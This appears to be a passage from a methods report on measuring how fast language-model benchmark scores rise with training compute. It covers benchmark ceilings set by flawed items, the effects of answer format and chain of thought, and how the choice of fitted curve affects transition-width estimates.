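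Early improvement is much easier to detect on tests with written answers, because guessing earns almost nothing and scores near the floor have little noise. A model that is 2% of the way up such a test should solve about 5 of 250 items, and it has less than a 1% chance of solving none. The rise is therefore visible 2.7 OOM below the midpoint, almost a full OOM earlier than on a four-option multiple-choice test.

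One response to the noise is to drop the weakest models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their main curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. This is reasonable for their aim of forecasting larger models, but riskier for measuring a width, because it removes the lower end of the transition. Five points is 6.7% of the range from chance to a perfect score when chance is 25%, and 10% when chance is 50%.

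The filter also selects for luck. On a 250-item test, a model whose true score is 3 points above chance passes about a quarter of the time, and only when its measured score is above its true score. A cut-off based on training compute avoids this bias because it doesn't depend on the score.

### Measuring the ceiling

Measuring the ceiling means checking the items for mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. After weighting the subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark has errors:

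| Problem | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

It is tempting to subtract 6.49% from 100% and use 93.5% as the ceiling. But a faultless model would still match the key on some flawed items, for instance by picking the intended one of two correct options. The ceiling is therefore

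ceiling = 1 − flawed share × (1 − match rate)

where the match rate is the share of flawed items on which a faultless model would agree with the key. If it misses only the items with a wrong key or no correct option, MMLU's ceiling is 98%.

The choice of ceiling within this range has a modest effect on a width estimated from the middle of the curve. The estimate of 3.3 OOM from the smallest and largest Llama 2 models assumed a ceiling of 100%, and it falls to 3.2 with a ceiling of 98% and 3.0 with 93.5%. The choice matters more near the top of the curve, where it determines whether the leading models of mid-2024 had completed the transition. Their score of roughly 88% is 84% of the way from floor to ceiling if the ceiling is 100%, and 92% of the way if it is 93.5%.

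The ceiling can matter a lot for single subjects. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, most often a wrong answer key. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions but 91% on those without errors. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 60% is 47% of the way from floor to ceiling, and a score of 91% is 88% of the way.

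The match rate varies a lot between benchmarks. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 benchmarks. They gave each question to several strong models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. These 27 problems give an error rate of 9%, which suggests a ceiling of 91%.

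However, cleaning the sample lowered the average number of errors per model only from 10.1 to 5.2. The flawed problems had caused about 5 errors per model out of 300 problems, so models were matching the answer key on roughly four in five of the flawed problems, and the practical ceiling was about 98%. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, 30 of 300 items had flaws, and the average number of errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3. That implies a match rate of about half and a ceiling of 95%. In MMLU virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores imply a match rate of a little over a third.

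These match rates come from real models, whose training data may have included the answer keys. Gema and colleagues suspect this happened in formal logic and professional law, where some models scored at least as high on flawed questions as on sound ones. A model that has memorized wrong answers from the key can score above the ceiling for a model that makes no mistakes.

Error rates also differ too much between benchmarks for any default to be safe. Vendrow and colleagues found no flawed items in two of the three BIG-Bench tasks they checked and 9 out of 200 in the third. These rates were probably low because a program had generated the questions. They removed 86 of 250 items from one reading comprehension benchmark. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric language model, describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 5.3% of items overall and between 0.6% and 18.2% from individual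 benchmarks.

### When an audit misses errors

Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds, because a flawed question would be missed if every model agreed with the key. The history of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how large an undercount can be. When Epoch AI introduced it, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later Epoch AI released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of problems.

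For the first version, Epoch AI now rescales scores using error rates of 43% for the three easier tiers and 40% for the hardest. Epoch AI had reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the easier tiers, with a standard error of 3 points. If the ceiling is 57%, that score is 67% of the way to the ceiling, with a standard error of 5 points. With the original estimated error rate of 1 in 20, it would have been 40% of the way.

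The 57% figure assumes that models score zero on flawed problems. This is more plausible here than on GSM8K, because a model has to produce an exact answer and will rarely match a wrong answer key by luck. But some errors may not change the answer, in which case the ceiling is higher.

Models can reduce the human work needed for audits. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they compared how well two curves fit the answers, one in which stronger models agree with the key more often and one in which they agree less often. A strong language model, after weighing the answers of several others, judged that 95% of the 200 items that best fit the second curve had wrong keys. Such items are a good place for human reviewers to start, but estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample.

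### Estimating the ceiling from the scores

If a benchmark has not been audited, its ceiling can be fitted as another parameter. Krajewski and colleagues did this for 12 benchmarks, fitting to models trained with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP and testing the predictions on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The fitted ceiling stayed at 100% for seven benchmarks, and the table shows the other five. The last column gives the larger models' approximate accuracy, estimated by dividing their average absolute prediction error by their average relative error.

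| Benchmark | Task | Fitted ceiling | Accuracy of larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 94.7% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a passage continues | 91.2% | 80% |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 90.3% | 81% |
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 77.6% | 73% |
| WebQS | factual questions with written answers | 51.0% | 23% |

Krajewski and colleagues consider the first three ceilings meaningful and the last two unlikely to be correct. The models covered more of the curve on the first three benchmarks. The larger models were 60% to 75% of the way from the floor to 100% on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA, but less than halfway on WinoGrande and less than a quarter of the way on WebQS. Scores from only the lower half of a curve can fit either a low ceiling with a steep slope or a high ceiling with a gentle one.

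The plausible ceilings are uncertain too, because Krajewski and colleagues do not say whether these are raw accuracies or scores rescaled for chance. If they are rescaled, the ceilings in raw accuracy are 95% for PIQA, 93% for HellaSwag and 89% for WinoGrande. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which is above the fitted ceiling in either case, although the prompt was different.

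A good forecast is not evidence for a ceiling either. On WebQS, adding the implausible 51% ceiling cut the average relative error on the larger models from 7.3% to 1.3%. Those models were less than one OOM beyond the fitted data, and a curve with the wrong ceiling can still follow the scores closely over that distance. The same curve would give a very misleading width, because it puts a score of 23% at 45% of the way to the ceiling.

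*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports similar trouble with limits extrapolated from score trends. Later scores exceeded the forecast 43% of the time, which is close to the rate expected of an unbiased forecast but too often for an upper limit. A direct statistical estimate of the highest possible score equaled the best score so far on every benchmark. One fit put the limit on AIME, a mathematics competition, at 48% when a model had already scored 63%, because the software allowed curves that slope downward.

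### Choosing a ceiling

If an audit is feasible, measuring the ceiling is better than fitting it. The cleanest method is to remove the flawed items, rescore every model on the rest and set the ceiling to 100%. This requires results for each item. If only total scores are available, the formula with the match rate gives a range for the ceiling. An audit can use a random sample of the benchmark. If 6% of 200 sampled items have flaws, the standard error of that estimate is 1.7 percentage points.

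Fitting the ceiling makes sense if nobody has audited the benchmark and several models, preferably from more than one family, have stopped improving over at least half an order of magnitude of compute. The fitted value should be no lower than the best score any model has legitimately achieved under the same conditions, and it should barely change when the strongest model is left out of the fit. It also helps to read a few dozen of the items that the best models miss, because if most of them are sound, the plateau reflects the models and not the benchmark.

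If neither is possible, researchers should report the width as a range, calculated with a ceiling of 100% and with the lowest plausible ceiling. For example, if two models one OOM apart score 35% and 50% on a four-option test, the width is 3.7 OOM with a ceiling of 100%, 3.6 with 90% and 3.2 with 75%. When even the range is too speculative, researchers can report the compute needed to go from one raw score to another, which doesn't require a ceiling. In this example, going from 35% to 50% takes one OOM.

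## Fixing the prompt and the answer format

On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, Llama 3 8B scores 60.2% in a public leaderboard's test and 78.6% in Meta's own. Both prompts include 25 solved questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) attributes gaps like this one to the answer format. A transition width therefore depends on the prompt and answer format as well as on the benchmark.

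### Ways to ask and ways to score

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt also includes solved examples before the question, and the standard MMLU test uses five. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, either because the examples contain such steps or because the prompt asks for them.

There are also two common ways to score multiple-choice questions. For example, a question might be "What is the Earth's core mostly made of?", with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the letter format, which MMLU normally uses, the prompt lists the options as A to D and the model picks a letter. In the full-answer format, often called cloze, the prompt leaves out the options. The tester places each option after the question in turn and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability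 as its answer.

The full-answer format is close to ordinary text prediction, so even weak models can handle it. However, the model never compares the options directly, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) explains. The format also cannot deal properly with an option such as "none of the above", which lowers the highest score a model can reach. Long answers are less probable than short ones whatever they mean, so testers usually adjust for length, but in different ways. This is partly why published full-answer scores for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge range from 43% to 54%. In the letter format, the order of the options can affect the result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that this is impossible when the model sees one option at a time.

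### Telling a shift from a change of slope

A new prompt can move the midpoint, change the slope or do both, and it is hard to tell which from gains in percentage points. Suppose a prompt moves the midpoint of a four-option test down by one OOM and leaves the slope at 1.5. A model 3 OOM below the old midpoint gains 2.7 points, and a model 0.5 OOM below it gains 27. The prompt has shifted the whole curve by the same distance, even though these gains make it look as if it mainly helps large models.

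Log-odds make the difference visible. With p as the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling, the logistic formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = slope × (x − midpoint)

This is a straight line in x, the logarithm of training compute. If a prompt only moves the midpoint, the new line is parallel to the old one, and the horizontal distance between them is the shift in OOM. If the lines are not parallel, the prompt has changed the slope. The comparison needs at least two models, preferably more, that are well inside the transition with both prompts.

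MMLU is a good test case because Gu and colleagues scored the same models in both formats, with five examples each time:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Letters | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.8 × 10^21 | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 1.2 × 10^22 | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66.6% | 51.1% |
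| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 60.7% |

The answer format changes both the slope and the midpoint of the transition. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a straight line through the log-odds of the six full-answer scores has a slope of 0.64 per OOM, which gives a width of 6.9 OOM. A lower ceiling would make the transition narrower. A line through the four Llama letter scores has a slope of 0.97 per OOM and a width of 4.5 OOM, and its midpoint is about one OOM lower.

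The letter scores don't follow a single logistic curve, though. The Llama line, extended downwards, predicts 38% for Pythia 6.7B, but that model scored at chance.

The number of examples in the prompt matters much less on MMLU. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found no meaningful difference between zero and five examples in where scores rise above chance. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, chain of thought raised the MMLU scores of post-trained models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and slightly lowered those of base models.

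### Letter scores that stay at chance

The Pythia scores are typical of weaker models. Of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested, eight scored between 25% and 30% on MMLU with letters and between 31% and 42% with full answers. A preference for common words may explain part of the lowest full-answer scores, but not the gap on ARC-Easy, where Falcon 7B scored 25.3% with letters and 80.6% with full answers.

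A model apparently has to learn to match answers to letters before its letter score can reflect its knowledge. Gu and colleagues tracked the letter score and the full-answer score on MMLU while one model, OLMo 7B-0424, was training. The letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, while the full-answer score was already well above chance. The letter score then rose past the full-answer score, which leveled off.

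The compute at which this happens depends heavily on the training recipe. An earlier OLMo 7B, with the same number of parameters and slightly more training tokens, finished at 28.3% with letters, compared with 54.4% for the 0424 version. Their full-answer scores were almost the same, at 40.5% and 42.4%. Someone with only the letter scores would conclude that the newer recipe had greatly improved the model's knowledge. (Differences of this kind are what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues try to remove by giving every model the same task-relevant training.)

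Even strong models sometimes score higher with full answers than with letters. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, Llama 3 8B scored 63.8% with letters and 81.8% with full answers.

### Chain of thought in 2022

Letting a model write out its reasoning can change a curve even more than the answer format does. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models eight solved mathematics problems, either with answers alone or with the steps written out. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

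| Model | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Chain of thought seems to start helping below the roughly 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues concluded were necessary. In their own table, PaLM 62B tripled its score and LaMDA 68B improved too. The threshold can't be located precisely, because the only model between 8 and 62 billion parameters was UL2 20B, which went from 4.1% to 4.4%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the threshold at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The PaLM models are consistent with this. They trained on about 780 billion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the 8B model and 2.9 × 10^23 for the 62B.

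PaLM's transition is also narrower with steps than with answers only. With a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of the answer-only scores are −2.97, −2.24 and −1.52, which lie almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of 0.79 per OOM, giving a width of 5.6 OOM. With steps, the log-odds are −3.15, −0.85 and 0.28, and the line from the smallest to the largest model has a slope of 1.9 per OOM, giving a width of 2.3 OOM. The midpoint falls by about 2 OOM, from roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^24, though the higher figure is an extrapolation far beyond the largest model.

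These widths are rough because the 8B scores are close to the floor. If guessing earned 2.5%, they would be 4.0 and 1.9 OOM. Either way, chain of thought cuts the width by half or more. The slope of the chain-of-thought scores also falls, from 2.6 between the two smaller models to 1.2 between the two larger ones. As with letters, part of the early rise may come from models learning to use the format. Wei and colleagues found that the smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

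Both the content and the position of the reasoning steps matter. When LaMDA 137B wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it scored about 6%, no better than when it gave only the answer. The choice of examples has a smaller effect. With examples written by other people, written in a terser style, or taken from the GSM8K training set, the model scored between 11.1% and 17.6%. On a curve with a slope of 1.9, that range corresponds to about 0.3 OOM of compute.

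The threshold also depends on the task. PaLM 8B already gained 4 points from chain of thought on MAWPS, a set of easier arithmetic problems, while GPT-3 175B lost 6 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

Later in 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, with three examples per task. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) lists their result among earlier claims about which models benefit: the gain grew with scale and was zero or negative for the smaller InstructGPT models, OpenAI's post-trained versions of GPT-3.

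### Recent small models

Models with around 8 billion parameters now gain enormously from chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 post-trained open models with up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K (28 of them on BIG-Bench Hard), and six larger ones. The table shows accuracy when the tester started the answer for the model and stopped it after a few words, and when the model could reason first:

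| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | BIG-Bench Hard, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 24% | 94% | 49% | 82% |
| Median of the smaller models | 26% | 92% | 56% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35% | 95% | 64% | 85% |

The 2022 finding that chain of thought hurts small models rarely holds now. Chain of thought lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of eight model series, where the models within each series differ only in size. The number of series depended on the benchmark and on how the tester obtained the direct answer.

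However, "small" refers to parameters. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on about 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below PaLM 540B's 2.5 × 10^24. Yet Qwen3 8B scores 94% on GSM8K with steps, while PaLM 540B scored 57%. Better data and post-training probably explain most of that difference, so the 2022 threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies to the training recipes of that time.

Ariel and colleagues also found that many models reason even when the prompt asks for only the answer. On GSM8K, 43% of replies to such prompts ran past 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B scored 56% when asked for only the answer, but 35% when the tester cut its replies short. An "answer-only" curve can therefore reflect a good deal of chain-of-thought reasoning, in amounts that vary from model to model.

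The measured effect of few-shot examples also depends on how answers are elicited and scored. Adding five GSM8K examples with bare answers cut the share of long replies from 44% to 4%, and average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. When the tester forced a short answer, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, five examples raised accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring but only 1.4 points when correct answers in the wrong format also counted, so the examples mostly taught the format.

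### Fine-tuning and the emergence law

Training on examples moves the start of a rise, unlike adding extra examples to the prompt. Snell and colleagues took snapshots of the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter OpenLLaMA models at different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot further on a single task (fine-tuning) and compared the result with the original snapshot.

Their horizontal axis is pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores. They describe accuracy as a flat line followed by a straight rise:

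accuracy = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the floor, A is the steepness and E is the point of emergence, the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. Fine-tuning moved E to higher losses, which means weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues summarize this in an "emergence law":

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. To predict when ordinary prompted models will start to score above chance, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

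They fitted the law to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were at or near chance without fine-tuning, and checked it against the larger models. A prediction counted as a success if it was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true E. The table gives the longest successful lead, in terms of the compute of the earliest model past the threshold:

| Benchmark | Lead in compute | Lead in OOM | Error at that lead |
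|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 0.63 | 0.076 nats |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 0.59 | 0.044 nats |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3× | 0.36 | 0.026 nats |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 0.28 | 0.003 nats |

This is better than having no forecast, but the 0.1-nat margin for success is generous. In the Llama 2 family, loss falls by 0.25 nats between the 7B and 70B models, so the margin corresponds to about 0.4 OOM, which is as long as some of the leads. The fits can also be fragile. On GSM8K, a prediction with a shorter lead than the best one narrowly failed. On MMLU, leaving out the two largest fine-tuning sets raised the error from 0.04 to 1.0 nats.

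Snell and colleagues also applied the law to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model they tested scored below 0.2%. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

It is unclear why fine-tuning has this effect, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. Updating only a tiny set of parameters moved E about as far as full fine-tuning, which would make sense if fine-tuning mostly brought out skills the model already had. On MMLU, one of those skills could be answering with letters.

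The law's main limitation for measuring a transition width is that it predicts only where the rise begins. Its straight line never levels off, so it gives no midpoint or 90% mark.

### Accuracy as a function of compute and context

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put the prompt into the formula. They model accuracy as a product:

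accuracy = [1 − exp(−a × compute^α)] × [1 − exp(−b × context^β)] × penalty

Context is the length of the prompt in tokens, and a, α, b and β are fitted constants. The penalty term pushes accuracy towards zero when the prompt is longer than the model can handle. The data come from 12 versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B with different context limits, tested with up to 511 examples in the prompt. The average error was 1.0 percentage point on arithmetic and 3.7 on common-sense questions.

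The compute term implies a width. It reaches 10% of its maximum when a × compute^α is 0.105 and 90% when it is 2.30, a ratio of 21.9, so

width = log₁₀(21.9) / α = 1.34 / α

The fitted α is 0.26 for arithmetic and 0.40 for common sense, which gives widths of 5.2 and 3.3 OOM. But the fit covers only 0.3 OOM of compute, so these are long extrapolations. The formula also assumes that accuracy starts at zero, although guessing gets 20% to 50% of the common-sense questions right.

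Since the terms multiply, a longer prompt would raise accuracy by the same proportion at every level of compute, changing the height of the curve but not its midpoint or width. Wei and colleagues found that written-out steps helped large models and hurt small ones, so this can't be true of every prompt. It may be a fair approximation when the only change is more examples of the same kind, but the two model sizes are too close together to test it well.

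The formula was reasonably accurate for most of five other models, which span 1.9 orders of magnitude. It was within about 3 points for Llama 2 70B on both kinds of question. But it underestimated Gemma 2 2B by 26 points on common-sense questions.

### One protocol, or the best one for each model

A protocol consists of the prompt, the answer format and the scoring rules. One of the two sound ways to choose it is to use the same protocol for every model. This is the natural choice for studying a particular use, such as answering exam questions by letter, but the curve then includes the training compute that models need to learn the format.

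The other is to test every model with the same short list of protocols and take each model's best score. Gu and colleagues recommend this for the two multiple-choice formats. For the six models in the MMLU table, the best scores lie close to one straight line in log-odds, with a width of 4.5 OOM and no jump between Pythia and Llama. On small benchmarks, taking the better of two scores also raises the floor above chance. If the two scores are independent and both at chance, the better one is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, or about 1.5 points on a four-option test with 250 items.

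Combining scores from different publications is neither of these, and it can create a false jump. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are 0.66 OOM apart in compute:

| Scores used | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers for both | 59.4% | 60.2% | 0.8 points |
| Letters for both | 67.6% | 78.6% | 11.0 points |
| Full answers for the first, letters for the second | 59.4% | 78.6% | 19.2 points |

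Using letters for both models implies a width of 4.5 OOM, while mixing letters and full answers implies 2.7 OOM. Mixing the formats is an easy mistake because testers tended to use full answers for older models and letters for newer ones, often under the same benchmark name.

Researchers who publish a width should therefore state which approach they took, how many examples the prompt contained and whether the model could reason before answering. If the model was meant to answer directly, they should also say whether the tester enforced this or only asked for it. The floor and ceiling need to come from the same protocol as the scores.

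## Choosing and fitting the curve

The logistic is the usual curve for fitting how a benchmark's scores rise with training compute, but several other curves fit the same scores and can give quite different widths. The choice of curve has little effect on the width if the models' scores span the whole transition, but a large effect if they cover only the lower part.

### Candidate curves

The logistic has four parameters: floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope. Some papers write it in a form that looks unrelated to the one used so far. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling as

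1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is compute and C_mid is the midpoint. They apply it to reinforcement learning compute, but it is the same logistic. The slope per OOM is 2.30 × B, so the transition width is 1.91 / B.

A logistic is symmetric. Going from 10% to 50% of the way up takes as much compute as going from 50% to 90%, and there is no obvious reason why language models should behave like that. Krajewski and colleagues use an asymmetric curve with only two parameters, called the simple law below:

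−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Accuracy here is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Each time compute grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), −ln(accuracy) halves, so accuracy rises to its square root, for example from 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. With α = 0.2, each of these steps takes 32 times as much compute.

The simple law is also S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Its transition width is 1.34 / α, the same as that of the compute term in Montgomery and colleagues' formula.

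The table compares the two curves when both have a transition width of 3 OOM:

| Part of the rise | Logistic | Simple law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.6 OOM | 0.7 OOM |
| 10% to 50% | 1.5 OOM | 1.2 OOM |
| 50% to 90% | 1.5 OOM | 1.8 OOM |
| 90% to 99% | 1.6 OOM | 2.3 OOM |

The simple law leaves the floor quickly and approaches the ceiling slowly. A benchmark that follows it will therefore look more sudden at the start than one that follows a logistic curve of the same width.

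The broken power law, which Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed for many kinds of machine learning results, is more flexible:

accuracy = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

On log-log axes, the gap between accuracy and the constant a follows one straight line well below compute d and another well above it. The exponents c₀ and c₁ set the steepness of the two lines, and f sets how gradually the curve bends between them.

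A curve with these six parameters can take many shapes, but it can also rise above 100%. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to all their models, its limit for GSM8K was 152%. The fitted d was also above the compute of their largest model on all twelve benchmarks, so the extra parameters described a gentle bend rather than an observed break. Calculating a width from such a curve requires choosing a ceiling separately.

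A monotone spline, which joins short polynomial pieces into a curve that never falls, constrains the shape even less. Zhang and colleagues fitted the upper edge of scores with both a plain logistic and a monotone spline passed through a logistic function to keep it between 0 and 1. On newer models, the average coverage error was 2.4% for the spline and 2.2% for the logistic, and the fitting penalties were almost identical.

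The spline's flexibility did not help in that test, even though the test stayed within the range of compute used for fitting, where a spline should do best. Beyond its last data point, a spline's shape is mostly arbitrary, so a width from a spline is trustworthy only if the models reach both the 10% and the 90% mark. The rule that the curve never falls also fits the upper edge better than it fits base models, because in the same data a base model often scores lower than another base model trained with less compute.

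### Two-step fits

Another approach is to predict a loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. Meta forecast Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge this way. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, extended the method to eight benchmarks in the full-answer format. Their loss measures how badly a model predicts the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte:

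task loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k × (task loss − L₀)))

Task loss is useful mainly because it can improve steadily in models whose accuracy is still close to chance. Using parameters and tokens as separate inputs also accounts for small models with very long training runs.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used these to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The two larger models took about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest of the 16, but the predictions were off by only 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points on average. Predicting accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step gave average errors of more than 30 points.

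The first step can be inaccurate. On the two ARC benchmarks, the predicted task loss was off by 7% to 16%, and the predicted accuracy by 9% to 18% of its true value. Loss on ordinary text seems easier to predict. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) predicted it to within 1.1% for a model with 33 times the compute of any model in the fit.

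The relationship between loss and accuracy, used in the second step, varies significantly between training datasets and between ways of filtering them, so *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate curve for every benchmark and training dataset. A single curve for models from several families may therefore be wrong for most of them.

A two-step fit can also level off below the ceiling of its second curve. Bhagia and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the second curve sensible, but the first formula never lets the loss fall below E. Suppose E is 0.5 bits per byte and the second curve runs from 0 to 100% with its midpoint at a loss of 0.8 and k equal to 8. Even with unlimited compute, the predicted accuracy would stop at 92%. Anyone who calculates a transition width from a two-step fit needs to check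 where the combined curve levels off.

### Back-tests within one training recipe

Krajewski and colleagues ran an unusually clean back-test, in which they fit curves to smaller models and checked the predictions against larger ones. In 130 experiments, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The main fits used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best way to divide training compute between model size and data. These models used 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the held-out models used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of them.

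The table shows the average absolute error on the held-out models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Task | Simple law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | easier school science questions | 1.86 | 5.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| SciQ | science exam questions | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| HellaSwag | continuing a passage | 2.98 | 1.73 |
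| WinoGrande | resolving pronouns | 1.19 | 3.63 |
| WebQS | factual questions | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 2.59 | 4.24 |
| LAMBADA | predicting a passage's last word | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 5.59 | 8.07 |
| HumanEval | short programming problems | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| LBPP | harder programming problems | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 2.03 | 2.54 |

The simple law has the lower average error, but each curve does better on six benchmarks, and more than half of the total difference comes from ARC-Easy. The broken power law did better on PIQA, HellaSwag, WebQS and LAMBADA. These are four of the five benchmarks where the simple law's ceiling was fitted below 100% when it was allowed to vary, so the broken power law probably did better there because it can level off early.

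In a separate comparison, whose averages do not match those in the table, the errors were 1.5 points for the simple law, 2.0 for the broken law and 4.4 to 4.7 for two-step fits. The broken law matched the models used for fitting most closely, but it predicted the larger models less accurately than the simple law did. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step errors to mistakes in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy. When they varied the maximum compute in the fitting data, the two-step fits also needed data from larger models before their predictions became reliable.

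This seems to contradict the result of Bhagia and colleagues, whose one-step predictions failed badly. But they extrapolated about two OOM from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, whose accuracy probably contained much less information than their loss, while the test here extrapolated less than one OOM from models that were already well above chance on most benchmarks. Together, the results don't establish that either method is better overall, but they suggest that a two-step fit is most useful when the small models score barely above chance.

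Krajewski and colleagues tested the simple law only on dense Transformers from one recipe, without post-training. They did not fit a logistic directly against compute, so their results do not show whether the simple law fits better than one. The data mixture also matters. When they repeated the experiment with a web-only dataset at 44 levels of compute up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the simple law again fitted well on eight benchmarks, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

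For models with other ratios of tokens to parameters, they replace the right side of the formula with two terms:

−ln(accuracy) = A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

The average error on held-out models was 1.8 points. This version could place a model such as Llama 3 8B more fairly than a single compute figure does, but its transition width depends on how developers divide the compute.

### Harder tests

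Errors grow when the models come from many developers. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) split 38 models into four groups by release date and predicted each later group from the ones before it. They looked only at the best models for their compute, on the six benchmarks Zhang and colleagues also used. A logistic in the logarithm of compute had a root-mean-square error of 11.9 points. Using a general capability score as an intermediate step reduced this to 10.5, while using ratings from human votes instead raised it to 19.7. They had already adjusted the compute of models with very long training runs, so most of the error must have other causes, such as differences between training recipes.

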